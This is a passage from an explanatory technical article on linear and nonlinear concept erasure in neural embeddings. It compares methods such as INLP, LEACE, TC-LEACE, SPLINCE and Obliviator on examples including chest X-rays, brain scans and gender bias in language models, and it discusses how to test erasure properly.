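- a linear probe could identify the nuisance perfectly from the nuisance features alone;
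- among the examples closest to that probe's boundary, the target features also predict the nuisance.

Using the target features cannot make such a probe more accurate, but the probe will still give them some weight if training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution after long training on data that a linear probe can separate perfectly.

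Suppose that x₁ is 1 for tugs and −1 for tankers, while x₂ is positive for recorder A and negative for recorder B:

| Clip | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tug on A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tanker on A | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Tug on B | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Tanker on B | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A recorder probe that uses only x₂ is always right, and the nearest clips are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that adds x₁ and x₂ is also always right, but every clip is 1.41 units from its boundary. Training therefore favours the sum, which gives ship type as much weight as the recorder.

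INLP would then delete the direction (1, 1), which replaces x₁ with (x₁ − x₂)/2. Tugs on A and tankers on B both end up at 0. Before the deletion, a ship classifier that used x₁ alone was always right. Now it cannot separate these two groups, and its output has become dependent on the recorder. A second round of INLP would delete the rest of the embedding.

Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers that did not rely on the nuisance. They trained each classifier on examples that all shared one value of the nuisance, so the nuisance could not help it predict the target. They then erased the nuisance without changing the classifier. A good eraser would not have changed its accuracy. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the nuisance, accuracy fell to chance whenever the nuisance and target were associated in the data that INLP used. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below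 60%, where chance is about 50%.

Stopping INLP early made a classifier rely more on the nuisance in an artificial text task where the target and nuisance labels agreed in 80% of examples. By the round when accuracy began to drop, changing the nuisance in a text shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. Adversarial training also failed to remove the nuisance fully, and it made a MultiNLI classifier that had ignored negation start using negation.

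This weakens amnesic probing, which takes a drop in accuracy after deleting a property as evidence that the model uses it. Deleting random directions is not a sufficient control, because random directions rarely contain much of the target. Elazar and colleagues' other control is more useful because it gives the model the true value of the deleted property, which would not restore any target information that INLP had also deleted.

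### Removing the hospital from brain scans

Rahbar found that the hospital can be decoded from untrained networks as well as from pretrained ones, and also tried to remove this information. INLP reduced the hospital score at the deepest layer from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat reduced it to zero. Rahbar then trained probes on all hospitals but one and tested them on the remaining one. For sex, balanced accuracy was 0.580 without removal, 0.616 with ComBat and 0.626 with INLP. For autism, which is associated with the hospital, ComBat did better than INLP because it preserves the target while adjusting for the hospital.

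Neither method gave a significant gain. Rahbar attributes this to the averaged embeddings containing little clinical information to begin with. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether removal would help with a target that the embeddings represent well.

The drawback of removal became clear in a different task, outlining brain structures. Rahbar attached a decoder to the frozen network and trained the decoder on scans from two hospitals. It used the network's output at all five depths, before any averaging over the image. Its Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference regions, divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is a perfect match.

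Removing the site directions at the deepest layer alone made almost no difference. Removing them at all five depths cut the Dice score on other hospitals from 0.84 to 0.18, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. Scores fell most for small, deep structures. The hippocampus score dropped from 0.83 to 0.004, compared with 0.83 to 0.65 for the cerebral cortex.

Rahbar concludes that the directions that carry the site also carry anatomy. That is likely, but the random control matched only the number of directions. Directions that separate hospitals probably have much more variance than random ones, and a decoder trained on the original output would perform worse after losing any high-variance direction. Retraining the decoder after the removal would show how much anatomical information was lost. There was also no obvious need for removal here, because the decoder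 already scored 0.84 on hospitals outside its training data.

### Why one eraser cannot do both jobs

LEACE can also delete part of the target, even though it does not train a probe. A hospital might share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, which shows up on the X-ray. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the tube as private because it reveals the patient's medical history, and studies the effect of erasing it from the embeddings.

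Let y be 1 for patients with pneumothorax and 0 for others, and let n be 1 for patients with a tube. A share q of patients have pneumothorax. Among patients with diagnosis y, μ_y is the mean embedding, ρ_y is the share with a tube, and c_y is the covariance between the embedding and the tube. The law of total covariance splits the overall covariance into an average within diagnoses and a part that comes from differences between them:

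Cov(x, n) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The conflict follows in four steps:

1. Linear guardedness for the tube across all patients means that the left side is zero.
2. Linear guardedness within each diagnosis means that c₀ and c₁ are zero.
3. If both hold, the last term must also be zero.
4. If both diagnoses occur and the tube is more common with one of them, this is possible only if μ₁ = μ₀. By the LEACE theorem, a linear probe then cannot learn the diagnosis.

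So if the hospital wants the embedding to keep a linear signal for the diagnosis, it has to choose between the two kinds of guardedness. Most patients with a tube have pneumothorax, so a probe for the diagnosis also predicts the tube to some extent. To cancel this, an overall eraser must make the embedding vary with the tube in the opposite direction among patients with the *same* diagnosis.

The tug and tanker example, with 80% tugs in summer and 80% tankers in winter, shows the effect with simple numbers. Suppose the embedding is a single number, 1 for tugs and 0 for tankers, so it reveals nothing about the season beyond the ship type. Its mean is 0.8 in summer and 0.2 in winter. Subtracting each season's mean and adding the overall mean of 0.5 makes the seasons equal on average:

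| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Tug | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Tanker | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Anyone who knows that a ship is a tug can now read the season from the embedding, which was impossible before. The gap between summer tugs and winter tankers, the two largest groups, has also shrunk from 1 to 0.4.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose *task-conditional LEACE* (TC-LEACE), which aims for guardedness within each diagnosis. It computes c₀ and c₁ from data labeled with both diagnosis and tube, then uses the LEACE formula to delete those directions (at most two). The same transformation applies to every embedding, so the hospital can use it without knowing a new patient's diagnosis. By design, the embedding can still predict the tube through the diagnosis.

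They tested it on 19,237 X-rays from one hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a frozen network trained on chest X-rays. The team fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained attackers to detect the tube on another, and tested them on a third. For the rows marked "same diagnosis", the attacker was given the diagnosis, and the score is computed only between patients who share it. All figures are AUROCs.

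| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's score by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. Despite the larger drop, LEACE did not clearly remove more of what the embeddings reveal beyond the diagnosis, since an attacker did about equally well within diagnoses after either method.

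A common privacy check would have missed this leak. Knowing the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC for the tube of ½ + ½(0.88 − 0.11), or about 0.89. An attacker who used the LEACE embeddings without the diagnosis reached only 0.804, so a hospital might conclude that the embeddings revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis, even though the attacker who knew the diagnosis could still use them to distinguish patients with and without a tube.

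About three quarters of the linear probe's loss with LEACE came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without. He and colleagues derive a formula for such losses. Let β be the difference between the two pneumothorax rates, here 0.77, and let Δ be the distance between the average scores of patients with and without pneumothorax, in standard deviations. Assume bell-shaped scores with the same spread in every group and the same Δ with and without a tube. For comparisons between pneumothorax with a tube and neither condition, erasure changes the AUROC from

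Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.89 would fall to about 0.61. For the X-rays, a fuller version of the calculation, based only on the original embeddings, put the loss from all comparisons across tube status at 0.146, when the actual loss was 0.128. A hospital can therefore estimate the cost before it erases anything.

Part of the original probe's score may have come from detecting tubes, and losing that shortcut could be good. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on X-rays without a tube, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.808. The original embeddings scored 0.886 on the same images, so neither method improved detection of untreated pneumothorax.

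The linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. This is possible because the guarantee covers only the data used for fitting. Those data had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions well. When the team included the released embeddings in the fitting data, a linear attacker within each of the two diagnoses scored 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

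Another method subtracts the average effect of the tube, much as the correction for season did. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this made the tube easier for a neural network to detect than it was in the unaltered embeddings. The network's AUROC for the tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text.

#### How general the advantage is

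He and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA with four frozen networks and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, attackers still detected the erased attribute among people with the same target label, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90, keeping 92–97% of their original advantage over chance.

TC-LEACE helped most when target and nuisance were strongly associated. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, it removed about two thirds of the linear probe's loss on comparisons across nuisance groups. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can delete two directions instead of one. Over all pairs, the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

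### Preserving the target's covariance

A different approach is to tell the eraser what to keep. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced a method now known as SPLINCE. It finds the matrix P that changes the embeddings least while meeting two conditions:

P Cov(x, n) = 0

P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The first condition gives linear guardedness for the nuisance, and the second preserves the covariance with the target exactly. Both conditions can hold at once unless the target and the nuisance covary with the embedding along the same direction.

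SPLINCE faces the same conflict. It preserves the representation's covariance with the target, which keeps μ₁ and μ₀ different, so the last term of the covariance formula is nonzero if target and nuisance are associated. Since the overall covariance with the nuisance is zero, some must remain within at least one target class.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proved that the choice between any two projections that delete the same directions makes no difference to a new linear probe trained without a penalty on large weights. This applies to the choice between SPLINCE and LEACE and to the choice between LEACE and an orthogonal projection. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

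The choice matters more when the probe has a penalty or when nobody retrains the later layers. The team tested the second case by erasing gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of language models, while trying to preserve factual gender, as in "waitress". They estimated the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of the model continuing with "he" rather than "she". A factor of 1 means no effect.

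| | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Factual gender, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Factual gender, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes, but SPLINCE kept more of the effect of factual gender. In Llama 2, SPLINCE made that effect stronger than in the original model, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. SPLINCE can also change embeddings more than LEACE does, and it sometimes fails in middle layers.

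### What nonlinear probes recover

Linear guardedness leaves groups with different spreads and shapes, and a nonlinear probe can use those differences. On CelebA after LEACE, new linear probes detected the erased attribute with an average AUROC of only about 0.54–0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90.

Protecting against one kind of nonlinear probe doesn't protect against others. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word vectors after expanding them into nonlinear features. When they used polynomial features, a probe with the same features fell to 59% accuracy on average, but a polynomial probe with different settings still reached 98%. A small neural network recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever features the team had used for the erasure.

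Newer methods try to make the whole distribution of embeddings the same for every group. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) does this with LEOPARD, a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions. They tested it on 768-dimensional BERT embeddings of the short biographies labelled with gender and profession. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear erasers. The table gives the accuracy of new neural-network probes.

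| | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Removing gender information so that neural networks could not recover it lowered profession accuracy by at least 14 points. On the same kind of data, R-LACE and LEACE removed it so that linear probes could not recover it, which lowered accuracy by about a point or less.

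The target accuracy lost to erasure depends partly on the method and the model. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of small networks that gradually reduce the statistical dependence between embedding and nuisance. They measure dependence with a score that, given enough data, is zero only if the two are independent. Their method, Obliviator, brought the accuracy of several kinds of nonlinear probe close to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above chance. When profession labels guided the erasure, profession accuracy fell only slightly for embeddings from a DeepSeek model. The loss was larger for BERT, and in a separate test on tweets it grew as the erased property became more strongly associated with the target.

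Even so, these results show only that the tested probes failed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees, and derives stronger ones for a method that combines independence from the erased property with the ability to reconstruct the original embedding.

Perfect nonlinear erasure would not resolve the conflict between overall and within-class guardedness either. Suppose a score depends on the diagnosis but not on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Patients with and without tubes have different rates of pneumothorax, so their scores must have different distributions overall. An embedding that is completely independent of the tube therefore cannot contain such a score. If it still contains information about the diagnosis, it must also contain information about the tube once the diagnosis is known.

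A similar leak is possible even if the target and nuisance are unrelated. Suppose they are independent coin flips and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone is no help in guessing the nuisance, but anyone who also knows the target can work out the nuisance exactly.

### Why chance on the fitting data proves nothing

People often check an eraser by training a new linear probe to predict the nuisance from the erased embeddings. The probe is bound to fail if they train it on the same data they used to fit LEACE. LEACE makes the group means equal in that data, so the best logistic regression gives every example the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5. The same would happen if the nuisance labels were random.

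On new data the means are no longer exactly equal, because LEACE estimated them from a limited sample. He and colleagues give an approximate formula for the difference that remains. If N is the number of examples used for fitting, p the share with the nuisance and d the number of dimensions, then after whitening the squared distance between the group means is about

(d − 1) / (N p(1 − p))

With 768 dimensions and 1,000 examples, half of them with the nuisance, this is about 3.1. For bell-shaped distributions, a linear probe that knew the remaining direction could reach an AUROC of about 0.89, or only about 0.55 with 100,000 examples. A real attacker would do somewhat worse because it also has to estimate the direction. The formula assumes that the original nuisance signal is strong compared with the estimation error and that the new data come from the same population, so data from a new hospital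 could differ by more.

A meaningful test of erasure needs separate people or recordings for fitting the eraser, training the attacker and measuring the attacker's success. The test should also include nonlinear attackers and report attacker success within each target class.

### Matching the removal to its purpose

A *robust* probe's score should not vary with the nuisance among examples of the same class. If tugs get the same distribution of scores on every recorder, the probe will recognise the same share of tugs however often each recorder captures them. Within-class erasure comes closest to this, although a linear method equalises only the average scores. Overall erasure corrects for the association in the fitting data, and that correction may be wrong in a harbour where the association is different. He and colleagues used X-rays from a single hospital, so they did not test whether TC-LEACE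 helps in new conditions. Rahbar found no significant gain from removing the site. Any eraser is therefore worth comparing with a probe trained on balanced data from the original embeddings.

Within-class erasure also needs every combination of target and nuisance. If recorder A captured all the tugs and recorder B all the tankers, the recorder never varies within a class, so c₀ and c₁ are zero and TC-LEACE removes nothing. Overall erasure would make tugs and tankers indistinguishable to a linear probe. Separating the effect of the recorder from that of the ship type would require recordings of the same ships on both devices.

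For *privacy*, the right choice depends on what the recipient is allowed to infer. A hospital that shares embeddings for diagnosing pneumothorax accepts that the diagnosis reveals something about the tube, so it should limit what the embeddings reveal beyond that. TC-LEACE is designed for this but does not stop neural networks from recovering the tube, while Obliviator and LEOPARD are designed to make the embeddings independent of the tube overall. He and colleagues therefore recommend nonlinear erasure within each class, which they do not provide, or controls such as restricted access and data-use agreements. If recipients must not be able to infer the tube from the embeddings at all, even through the diagnosis, the hospital needs overall independence and has to accept a less useful embedding.

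A *causal test* should change the property being tested and as little else as possible. If the property is associated with the target, overall erasure may also delete information about the target, and a model that uses only the target will then appear to use the property. Within-class erasure or SPLINCE can reduce this risk. Researchers can check for the problem, as Kumar and colleagues did, by applying the same deletion to a classifier trained on data in which the property does not vary. If that classifier also gets worse, the deletion has removed something other than the property.
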